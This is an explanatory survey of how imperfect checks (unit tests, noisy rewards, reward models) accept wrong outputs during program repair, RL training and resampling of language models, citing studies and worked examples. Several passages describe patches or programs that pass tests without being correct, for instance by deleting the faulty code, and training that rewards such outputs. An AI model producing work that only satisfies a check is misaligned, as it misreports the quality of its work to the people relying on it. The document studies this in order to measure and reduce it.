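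Wrong programs can still pass when a model revises its program after each failed test. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote patches for 449 software issues and then revised them against automatically generated tests. Before revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own evaluation, which the model could not see. After revision, 251 passed the generated tests, but 64 of these (25.5%) failed the hidden evaluation. Revision therefore produced 22 more patches that passed the generated tests, but only 8 more that passed both checks. For GPT-4o, the share of patches passing the generated tests that failed the hidden evaluation rose from 33.0% to 35.9%. These changes are small, and Wu and colleagues caution that other ways of using tests to guide revision may not have this effect.

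Programs that fail only on rare inputs are a separate problem, because e is then tiny. For example, a program that checks for leap years might answer "yes" for every year divisible by four. It would be wrong for only three years in any 400-year span, such as 1900, because most century years are not leap years. This program has a 27% chance of passing 175 tests on random years. For a fault that appears on one input in a million, a 99% chance of catching it would require about 4.6 million random tests.

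A tester who knows the calendar would include the year 1900 and catch the leap-year fault with a single test. Well-chosen tests can therefore catch more wrong outputs than the formula suggests, as the extended HumanEval tests also showed. But hand-written tests can also catch far fewer, because they tend to resemble one another. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes two examples from tools that repair programs automatically.

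In the first, a function that draws charts crashed when it received no data. A repair tool stopped the crash by making the function return immediately, so it never drew anything. The tests checked only that the function didn't crash, so the patched function passed. For this patch e is zero, and it would have passed any number of further tests of the same kind.

In the second example, a function crashed if either of two lists contained a missing item. The correct fix was to skip such items. The repair tool, which searched for a condition that fitted the tests, instead made the function skip its entire main loop whenever an unrelated setting was off. This change passed every test because the setting happened to be off in exactly the tests that had exposed the crash, and skipping the loop happened to give the expected output in those tests.

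### How often wrong patches pass in program repair

In program repair, researchers can directly count the wrong outputs that pass a check, because a repair tool searches a finite set of possible changes. They can record every patch that passes the tests, called a plausible patch, and then judge which ones are correct.

Long and Rinard did this for two tools, SPR and Prophet, in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2016). Each tool receives a program with a fault, at least one test that exposes the fault, and other tests that the program already passes. It uses records of which statements each test executes to rank the statements by how likely they are to be responsible for the fault. It then makes small changes to the highest-ranked statements, such as tightening a condition, adding an early exit or replacing one variable with another. Both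 tools search the same changes, but SPR orders them using hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a statistical model trained on patches by human developers.

The survivor formula doesn't apply to this search, because the candidates depend on the tests. For instance, when either tool adds a condition, the condition compares a variable with a value it took during the failing tests.

The study covered 69 faults in eight large open-source programs. For each fault, Long and Rinard built 16 search spaces by varying the number of statements considered (100, 200, 300 or 2,000) and switching two extensions on or off. One extension allowed more kinds of conditions, and the other allowed more complicated replacements. With the standard setting of 200 statements and no extensions, the search space for a fault contained tens of thousands of patch templates on average, and one template could produce several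 patches.

For 45 of the 69 faults, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. Long and Rinard ran both tools on the other 24 faults for up to 12 hours in each search space, recorded every plausible patch, and classified each one as correct or incorrect. Such classification is often hard, but they report that it was clear in these cases because the correct patches were small and matched the developers' own.

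Seven of the eight programs had between 12 and 773 tests each. The tools typically found hundreds to a thousand plausible patches per fault in these programs, but on average fewer than two correct ones. In the standard setting, SPR found 2,558 plausible patches for nine faults, of which 8 were correct, so q was 99.7%.

The eighth program, the interpreter for the programming language PHP, had 8,471 tests. SPR found 197 plausible patches for 12 faults. Only 15 of the patches were correct, so q was 92%. For three PHP faults, every plausible patch was correct. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the stronger test suite. This is probably right, though the programs also differed in other ways.

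The PHP result also shows how far a real test suite can be from a random sample. If the tests had been random and every wrong patch had failed at least 0.5% of them, the formula would predict practically no survivors, but SPR found 182. Most tests of a large program exercise features that a particular patch doesn't touch, so a wrong patch can pass thousands of them.

Wrong patches often passed by removing code. Long and Rinard discuss an earlier tool, Kali, that does little except remove code. Typically, a failing test ran the faulty code and few other tests did, so deleting that code stopped the failure, and the other tests did not detect the missing feature. In one study, GenProg, the best-known early repair tool, produced 110 plausible patches, of which 5 were correct. Most of the 110 amounted to deleting functionality. Adding at most two tests per fault stopped GenProg from producing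 any patches except the 5 correct ones. Many accepted errors can therefore share a weakness that a few well-chosen tests expose.

Even these counts understate the gap, because the tools usually ran out of time before trying every patch. When SPR considered 2,000 statements instead of 200, the number of plausible patches it found outside PHP fell from 2,558 to 751. The larger search space contained everything in the smaller one, but SPR spent more of its 12 hours on patches that failed.

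The larger search spaces contained correct patches for more faults, but the tools fixed fewer faults. The table shows Prophet's results when a user accepted the first patch that passed.

| Prophet's search space | Faults with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch passed first | Wrong patch passed first | No patch passed in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 200 statements, no extensions | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
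| Largest: 2,000 statements, both extensions | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Part of the loss came from the extra time that the larger search took, and the rest came from additional wrong patches that passed before the tool reached a correct one. The extension that allowed more kinds of conditions increased the number of plausible patches especially sharply, because it gave the tool more ways to fit the same tests by accident. In SPR's standard search outside PHP, the number of plausible patches rose from 2,558 to 10,823, while the number of correct patches found fell from 8 to 6.

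### The number of accepted errors and their probability

The q among patches that users would receive can be much lower than the q among all plausible patches. In its standard setting, Prophet found 2,849 plausible patches across the 24 faults, and only 25 were correct, so q was 99%. But for the 22 faults where it found any plausible patch, the first one to pass was correct 15 times, because Prophet's statistical model had placed the correct patches near the front. Among the patches a user would receive, q was therefore 32%.

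Long and Rinard calculated how many faults a developer could find correct patches for by reading up to ten plausible patches per fault, either in Prophet's order or in a random order. Outside PHP, a developer using Prophet's order would find correct patches for 5 faults after reading 45 patches, while one using a random order would expect to find them for about 2 faults after reading 76. The order made little difference for PHP, where the tests had already removed most wrong patches. The developer would find correct patches for 11 faults with Prophet's order and about 10 with a random order. These figures cover only faults that had a correct patch in some search space. For the other 45 faults, any plausible patch in those spaces would have been wrong.

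The same distinction applies to a language model, which draws outputs according to their probabilities instead of going through a list. Its q depends on how probable the accepted errors are compared with the correct outputs, not on how many there are. If a model chose uniformly among the 40 lists in the sorting example, q for the order check would be 95%. If it produced the correct list 90% of the time and otherwise chose uniformly among the 39 wrong lists, q would be about 5%, even though the gap is the same.

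A single accepted error can also make q high. Suppose a model produces [1, 2, 2] 30% of the time, the correct list 10% of the time, and lists that are out of order the rest of the time. Only the first two pass, so q is 30/40, or 75%. Requiring the list to contain three items as well would remove more than half of the gap but leave q unchanged, because [1, 2, 2] would still pass. To reduce q, a developer therefore needs to know which wrong outputs the model tends to produce.

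The survivor formula also has a version for probabilities. If a model produces a wrong program with probability w, and every wrong program fails a random test with probability at least e, then the wrong programs that pass k random tests have an expected total probability of at most w(1 − e)^k. This bound doesn't depend on N. For a model that is right 20% of the time, with e = 0.1, 20 random tests reduce q to 33% or less on average, and 50 tests reduce it to about 2% or less. That is far fewer than the 175 tests needed to eliminate a million wrong programs, because the model would hardly ever write most of them. The formula still assumes that the tests are random and that the programs don't depend on them.

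For programs written as text, the number of wrong programs that pass a check is well defined only if there is a limit on what counts as a candidate. Without one, anyone can add unused lines to a wrong program that passes and get as many new ones as they like, and the same is true of a correct program. Long and Rinard could compare the number of wrong programs that pass with the number of correct ones because their tools searched a fixed set of changes. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the ratios as specific to those tools and decline to combine results from different studies into one general error rate.

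Results vary widely across the studies in their review. PraPR repairs Java programs by trying many small changes. Liu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020), in *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair*, report that PraPR tested an average of about 2,800 patches per fault in one project and 29,800 in another. Wu and colleagues discuss 1,988 plausible PraPR patches, meaning patches that passed the tests. Of these, 83 were correct and the other 96% were wrong (q = 96%).

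For coding agents based on language models, a much smaller share of the passing outputs are known to be wrong. An audit called PatchDiff examined 877 patches that three systems had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, instead of only those the benchmark uses, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) were wrong. They also generated new tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 260 patches behaved differently from the fix on some input. Of these, 215 had passed all the developers' tests.

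A difference in behavior is not always an error, since the task may permit both results. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Another 594 patches passed both kinds of test but could still be incorrect. The true q for the 877 patches is therefore at least 7.8%, and probably higher.

Much of the difference between 96% for PraPR and the known errors in the PatchDiff audit probably arises because PraPR tries changes in bulk, while a language model uses the problem description and surrounding code to write a patch that is more likely to be right. The two studies also cover different programs, faults and tests, and they establish correctness in different ways. The test suites could accept just as many possible wrong patches in both cases, so the difference does not show that the tests used with coding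 agents are stricter.

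## The view that an imperfect check is good enough for training

Researchers who study training on imperfect checks hold roughly three views of how much the wrong outputs that pass matter. The most optimistic is that a check only has to accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Training then favors correct outputs on average, so the check's mistakes slow it down but don't change the final result. If this is right, a developer with a poor check can compensate by training for longer, which may be easier than writing a better check.

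The simplest argument for this view concerns average rewards. Suppose a check accepts every wrong output with the same probability, the false positive rate (FPR). Suppose it also accepts every correct output with the same probability, the true positive rate (TPR), which is one minus the false negative rate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the average reward of an output is then

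average reward = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × c

where c is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. As long as the TPR is higher than the FPR, correct outputs earn more on average. The check's errors shrink the difference between right and wrong but don't reverse it.

### Youden's index and the direction of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed this argument into a mathematical model of GRPO, the training algorithm that scores each output against others for the same prompt. The title refers to whether a check's errors change only the rate of learning or also its fate, meaning its final result. Their answer depends on a quantity called Youden's index:

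J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a check that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones. In the 20/10/70 example, 20% of outputs are correct, 10% are wrong but accepted, and 70% are wrong and rejected. The TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0.125, so J is 0.875.

To see how J affects training, let b be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average reward is TPR − J × b. GRPO's advantage formula then gives correct outputs an average advantage of J × b/σ and wrong outputs an average of −J × (1 − b)/σ, a difference of J/σ. In the example, these averages are about +1.53 and −0.38. The average for wrong outputs is only slightly negative because one in eight of them passes and receives an advantage of +1.53.

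If training treats all correct outputs as one option and all wrong outputs as another, b changes at the rate

db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The expression b(1 − b) appears twice for different reasons. GRPO learns from contrasts between correct and wrong outputs, so it learns little when one kind is rare. Probabilities near 0 or 1 also move less for a given change in the model's log-odds.

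Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether b rises or falls. If J is positive, b falls towards 0 and the model ends up always correct. If J is zero, training has no average effect. If J is negative, b rises until every output is wrong. This assumes that the model sometimes produces a correct output at the start, since b cannot move from exactly 1. Rad and colleagues also consider several kinds of correct and wrong output. This multiplies the rate by a positive number, so its sign doesn't change.

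On this view, a lower J only makes training slower. By Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb, training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as when it is 1. Their formula for the late stages of training gives a smaller slowdown if the check never rejects a correct output. The share of wrong outputs then falls as 4/(η²Jt²), where t is the number of steps, so training takes only about 1.4 times as many steps when J is 0.5.

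The conclusion changes if the developer penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. Many training recipes do this with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The wrong share then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, which is below its starting value if J is positive, at that value if J is zero, and above it if J is negative. A weaker check has less effect against the same penalty, so its errors now lower the final accuracy too.

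For example, suppose 80% of outputs are initially wrong and η is ten times the weight of the penalty. Solving the balance equation for two kinds of output gives a final accuracy of 87% with a perfect check. With a check that wrongly accepts 25% of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 25% of correct ones (J = 0.5), the final accuracy is 69%, and further training doesn't improve it.

### The code experiments

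Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems with no KL penalty. A test suite judged each program, and the software then reversed some verdicts at random, independently for each program. Each result is an average over five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

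| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of the change in accuracy matches the theory in every row. Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely moved when J was zero and collapsed when J was slightly negative. The experiment doesn't establish that noisy and clean training reach the same final accuracy, because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that the curves are consistent with a common endpoint.

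The two rows with a J of 0.3 are especially relevant to partial verifiers, whose errors are mostly false positives. The model gained 3.2 points when all the errors were false negatives, but only 1.8 when they were all false positives. The formula accounts for much of this difference through σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. When most outputs are wrong, a check that accepts 70% of the wrong ones produces widely varying rewards, so σ is large. At the model's starting accuracy, treating every problem as equally hard, J/σ is about 0.7 with the false positives and 1.6 with the false negatives. So even among random errors with the same J, false positives slowed early training more than false negatives did.

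### Larger experiments with random errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues found that training can succeed with a much smaller J (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, 2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, again without a KL penalty. The model wrote four answers to each question. With a fixed probability, the software reversed the rewards for all four, giving wrong answers 1 and correct answers 0.

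With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, J was only 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. At 50%, J is zero and the theory predicts no change in accuracy on average, but training collapsed.

The rise to 72% is probably weak evidence about how good a check needs to be, because the model improved almost as much when its answers weren't checked at all. In their next experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using any of 40 phrases common in careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy still rose 65 points to a peak of 70.2%, though it later fell as the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had.

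Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar experiment on code, using the model Qwen3 8B and a set of short Python problems. The model wrote 16 programs per problem. Each problem had three unit tests, and a program's reward was the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a chance that the software would reverse every test result for all 16 programs.

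Reversing every reward in a group exactly reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times its normal value, and 1 − 2f is also the value of J. The average update therefore still points in the right direction as long as f is below one half. (This leaves aside clipping, which limits the size of each update, and a small penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code.)

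With clean rewards, the trained model passed about 89% of the tests on held-out problems late in training. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that at reversal rates of up to 20%, and was about two points lower at 30%. The peak score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. These estimates are rough because the evaluation used only 90 problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A smaller experiment on multiple-choice science questions also found little difference between clean rewards and 30% reversals, but it had only one run for each.

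### Failures with a positive J

The way errors are distributed also matters. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual programs' results instead of whole groups, the peak score fell by about 4 points for each of two models. Reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it by 3 points for one model and almost 5 for the other. All these settings have the same J as 10% group reversals, which lowered the peak score by less than a point. Lv and colleagues had argued that reversing individual outputs would merely slow training, and chose whole-question reversals as the harder test. Plesner and colleagues point out that individual reversals change the ranking within a group, and GRPO's normalization can then produce a different update. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

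Other models tolerate random errors less well. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though J was 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning, which also held it back with clean rewards, and they consider such models of limited practical interest.

Plesner and colleagues' results also suggest that the reversals were not the only cause of the collapse. With clean rewards, the same Llama model passed 66% of tests at its peak but only 51% by the end of training. Small groups of outputs may also have contributed. The theory describes the average update, but an actual update uses only a few outputs per question, and its random variation can outweigh a weak signal. If the model stops producing correct outputs, training can no longer reinforce them.

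Gupta and Joshi also cite experiments in which random reversals lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty, which should make losses permanent according to Rad and colleagues' equations. They also omitted clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points. Cai and colleagues found that uncorrected noisy rewards gave worse results than clean ones, though they recovered most of the loss by adjusting the updates for the check's error rates. Training runs have limited budgets, so a check that only slows learning can still leave a developer with a worse model.

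Plesner and colleagues also tried a more realistic kind of error. Instead of running the tests, they asked a language model to predict whether each program would pass. Unlike the random reversals, this judge's errors depend on the program it reads. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 87%, compared with 90% for clean rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70% early in training and then fell to 65%, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges approved more than 90% of the programs that would pass, but the smaller judge's approvals were wrong more often. Plesner and colleagues did only one training run with each judge, and they caution that the runs do not show why the smaller one did worse.

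### Why the theorem does not carry over to deterministic checks

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) object that random reversals are a poor model of the rule-based checks developers use, which are usually deterministic. Plesner and colleagues also acknowledge that their random errors do not represent a check that repeatedly makes the same mistakes. A partial verifier usually does repeat its mistakes. For example, a test suite that never tries an empty list will always accept a program that fails only on empty lists.

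An ideal partial verifier never rejects a correct output, so its TPR is 1 and J equals 1 − FPR. J is therefore positive whenever the check rejects any of the model's wrong outputs. Taken at face value, the theorem wrongly implies that almost any partial verifier can train a model to be always correct. Even checking that an answer is inside a box would be enough, provided that some wrong answers lack the box. But a model that puts "7" in a box for every question always passes, so changing its answers can't increase its reward.

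The implication fails because the theorem assumes a constant false positive rate. If errors are random and the rate is 0.125, a given wrong output passes only some of the time and gets an average reward of 0.125, compared with 1 for a correct output, so training makes it less probable. If the check is deterministic, a wrong output that passes gets a reward of 1 every time, the same as a correct output. Training then reduces only the wrong outputs that the check rejects. As these disappear, those that pass make up a growing share of all wrong outputs, so the false positive rate rises.

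The next table follows the 20/10/70 example through training, assuming that the model continues to produce two correct outputs for every accepted error.

| Rejected outputs | Correct outputs | Accepted errors | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 66% | 33% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 1 | 0 |

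The check is the same in every row. As the equation predicts, the share of wrong outputs falls while J is positive, from 80% to 33%. It stops there because J reaches zero when the last rejected output disappears. With random errors and a constant J of 0.875, the share would have kept falling towards zero.

Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, and say that their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment. That doesn't guarantee the final result, because b can keep falling without ever reaching zero. Their experiments held the rates fixed, so they didn't test this case. They advise measuring J early in training, but an early measurement cannot distinguish a random check from a deterministic one, because J could start at 0.875 for both.

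Some evidence suggests that false positive rates change as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that judges answers without a reference answer. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83% as the models that wrote the answers became stronger. The study compared different models rather than following one through training, but a J measured on a weak model's outputs would have been misleading for a strong one.

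Rad and colleagues' equations can still describe a deterministic check if "accepted" replaces "correct". By that standard the check makes no mistakes, so J is 1 and training eliminates the rejected outputs. The equations also predict that, among the accepted outputs, the kind that is most probable at the start gradually displaces the others.

For example, suppose all the correct outputs use the same method and all the accepted errors contain the same mistake. The correct method starts at 20% of outputs and the mistake at 10%. Because the correct method is more common, the accepted-error share q falls from one third towards zero. Now suppose the correct outputs are instead divided evenly among four methods, each starting at 5%. The mistake, still at 10%, is then the most common kind of accepted output, and q rises towards 100%. J starts at 0.875 in both cases. These equations assume that the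 probability of each kind of output is adjusted independently, which isn't true of real models, so neither outcome is certain in practice.

Deterministic errors do not always harm training. Among the experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems, while a check that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy to almost zero.

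A developer can also make a deterministic check behave more like the random one in the theorem by drawing new test inputs for every verdict. A program that fails on 10% of inputs passes ten new random tests about 35% of the time, so its average reward is about 0.35, and training still favors correct programs over it. With ten fixed tests, the same program either always passes or always fails. New inputs help much less with rare faults, which random tests seldom catch.

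## The view that a partial check caps what resampling can achieve

A less optimistic view is that a partial check limits accuracy no matter how much computing a developer uses. Drawing outputs until one passes can't separate correct outputs from accepted errors, because both pass. On any one task, the accuracy of the returned outputs therefore can't exceed 1 − q, the correct share of the outputs that pass.

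In the 20/10/70 example, q is one third, so the cap is two-thirds. A developer who limits the number of draws will sometimes get no output at all, and a higher limit makes this rarer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of returning a correct output within N draws:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the probability that a draw passes, and a is the probability that it passes and is correct. The second factor is the chance that at least one of the N draws passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor, a/s, is the cap, and it doesn't depend on N.

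| Draws allowed | Correct output | Wrong output | No output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 34% | 17% | 49% |
| 5 | 55% | 28% | 17% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The number of wrong outputs grows in proportion to the number of correct ones, with one wrong output for every two correct ones. The formula assumes that the model doesn't change and that the draws are independent.

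### The same cap in training

RLVR changes the model, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. But with a KL penalty for leaving the starting model, the ideal solution has the same cap. The objective is then to maximize

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible model multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a deterministic check, every accepted output has a reward of 1, so correct outputs and accepted errors grow by the same factor and keep their original ratio.

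In the example, 76% of the ideal model's outputs pass when β is 0.5, and 98.5% pass when β is 0.2. In both cases, two-thirds of the passing outputs are correct. As β approaches zero, the share of rejected outputs also approaches zero, and the distribution of the model's outputs approaches that of the outputs resampling returns. Dorner, Chen and colleagues prove this limit in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025) and use it to explain why training a model to imitate its own accepted outputs can work about as well as reinforcement learning.

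The result isn't specific to the KL penalty. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure of distance from the starting model and sets a strict limit on it. The best model within the limit again scales the probabilities of all accepted outputs by a single factor. Once the limit is loose enough for every output to pass the check, loosening it further has no effect.

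When the check's errors are random, training can exceed the cap on resampling, which explains part of the disagreement with the more optimistic view. Suppose the check has an independent 12.5% chance of accepting a wrong output each time it sees one. Resampling is still capped at two-thirds correct, because it stops at the first pass even if that pass is a mistake. Training responds to the average reward, which is only 0.125 for a wrong output. With β at 0.2, the ideal model would be correct about 95% of the time, compared with 66% for a deterministic check that accepts the same share of wrong outputs.

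This derivation describes the ideal solution. Training may not reach it, and the ratio of correct outputs to wrong ones that pass the check can change along the way.

### Why more attempts can raise the share of wrong outputs

For a single task, q is the same on every draw, but across many tasks the share of wrong outputs among those returned can still grow with the number of attempts. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, 50% of the model's outputs are correct and 1% are wrong but pass the check. On a hard task, 1% are correct and 4% are wrong but pass. The cap is 98% on the easy task and 20% on the hard one.

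The last column of the table shows the average value per task if a correct output is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and no output 0.

| Attempts allowed | Correct output | Wrong output | No output | Wrong share of returned outputs | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 2.5% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 38.2% | 4.6% | 57.1% | 10.8% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 49.9% | 10.0% | 40.1% | 16.7% | 0.40 |
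| 10 | 53.0% | 17.0% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 0.36 |
| 50 | 58.3% | 37.9% | 3.8% | 39.4% | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 59.0% | 41.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 0.18 |

With one attempt per task, 51 of every 56 returned outputs come from easy tasks. Nearly all the easy tasks have a passing output within five attempts, so later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where four out of five passing outputs are wrong.

Moving from one attempt to unlimited attempts raises the share of correct outputs by 33.5 points and the share of wrong ones by 38.5 points. If the harm from a wrong output is more than about 0.87 times the benefit of a correct one, unlimited sampling is worse than a single attempt, even if computing is free. The best number of attempts is often in between. For example, five attempts give the highest value when the harm equals the benefit. If the harm is less than a quarter of the benefit, every extra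 attempt on a hard task still adds value on average, so the developer should never stop early.

### Weak and strong models on the same tests

Developers had hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by trying many times. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the check and the larger EvalPlus suites as the oracle, and collected at least 200 programs per task from each model for HumanEval and at least 50 for MBPP. Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that also passed the larger suite estimates the model's accuracy with unlimited draws.

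Weaker models had lower caps, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families, including Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command models. Many of the weaker models had a cap below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of resampling against these tests would let them match it.

Trying again doesn't help when the check has accepted a wrong output. For example, a model called CodeGen was asked for a program that returns the positive numbers in a list, and it wrote one that also converted each number to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed. A developer who had only those tests would have no reason to generate another program.

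The size of the effect depends heavily on the tests. Most of it came from tasks on which fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. These were 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks analyzed, so better tests for fewer than half of the tasks would probably raise the caps considerably. The larger suites can also be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, because the suite was probably faulty. Some of the remaining tasks don't specify clearly how to handle unusual inputs, such as an empty list, so it is debatable whether a few of the passing programs counted as wrong really are.

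They also measured how many attempts were worth making. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the check lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and no program earned nothing. They treated computing as free and averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the same samples. With a 4-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. If the penalty is high enough, it is best to make no attempts.

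The explanation is the same as in the two-task example. Most HumanEval tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. In a simplified calculation for Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues treated 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of programs correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. An attempt at a hard task therefore produces an accepted error 22% of the time and a correct program 13% of the time. Further attempts at hard tasks do more harm than good on average if the penalty for an accepted error is more than about 0.6 times the value of a correct program. In this calculation, the best number of attempts was three or fewer when the penalty was 0.7, 1 or 2 times that value.

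For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number of attempts was much larger when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed. They used tests written by people and leave open what would happen with model-written tests, which may also reject correct programs.

Wrong programs that passed the original tests also followed style instructions less often than correct programs did. These instructions asked for a particular naming style, a maximum line length or a comment on each line.

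### The 2026 replication

Iyengar's October 2026 paper includes a replication. For HumanEval and MBPP, it reuses the programs and test results that Stroebl and colleagues released, so only the analysis is new. For CodeContests, Iyengar ran 80,403 existing programs against the public tests and then against all the tests.

The replication measures the false positive rate instead of q. This rate was higher for stronger models. On HumanEval, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with accuracy across 17 models was 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, and the three models tested on CodeContests showed the same pattern.

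This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have lower caps, because q also depends on how often the model is correct. Suppose a strong model is correct 90% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time, with the false positive rates above. Wrong programs that pass the check make up 3.1% of the strong model's programs, so q is about 3%. They make up only 1.35% of the weak model's programs, but q is about 12% because so few of its programs are correct.

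Wrong programs from strong models probably pass more often because they tend to be nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs. A developer who changes models therefore needs to measure again how often wrong programs pass.

Checks that give a score are easier to adjust than pass/fail test suites, which have no passing score to reset. Iyengar compared a larger and a smaller Llama model using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. At a fixed passing score, the larger model's wrong mathematics answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give.

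### Why cheap measurements do not predict the limit

Dorner and colleagues show that when a check gives a score, extrapolating accuracy from a few draws to many can fail badly. A developer chooses a threshold and draws outputs until one scores above it. A higher threshold takes more draws and usually gives better outputs.

The following table describes two imaginary checks on the same 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are correct.

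| Score | Check A: correct | Check A: wrong | Check B: correct | Check B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Medium | 155 | 395 | 180 | 370 |
| Low | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

If the developer accepts medium and high scores, a trial can't distinguish the checks, because each accepts 600 outputs, one-third of which are correct, and resampling takes 1.7 draws on average. If the developer accepts only high scores, resampling takes 20 draws on average with either check, but accuracy is 90% with A and 40% with B.

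In general, if π is the model's accuracy on one attempt and r is the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate among the very highest scores, accuracy approaches

rπ / (rπ + 1 − π)

as the threshold rises. In the example, r is 36 for A and about 2.7 for B. Accuracy with few draws depends on how well the check identifies the worst outputs, while the limit depends on how well it ranks the best ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that measurements up to a given budget are consistent with a final accuracy of 0% and also with one of 100%. Even if a higher score never makes an output less likely to be correct, accuracy that is still rising could stop where it is or reach 100%. They observed the divergence in practice on a school mathematics question, where several verifiers gave similar accuracy with few draws and very different accuracy with many.

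Instead of using a threshold, one can draw a fixed number of outputs and return the highest-scoring one. Dorner and colleagues show that this method reaches the same limit, usually with more computation. A rare output can have a large effect under this method. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, consider an answer that outscores everything else but turns up only once in about 700 draws. It would appear in about 9% of sets of 64 answers, enough to change accuracy by more than six points, yet a trial of 100 draws would probably miss it. Such cases may be uncommon. In the 185 sets of scored answers they examined, the median accuracy curve was within about three points of its best value after ten answers.

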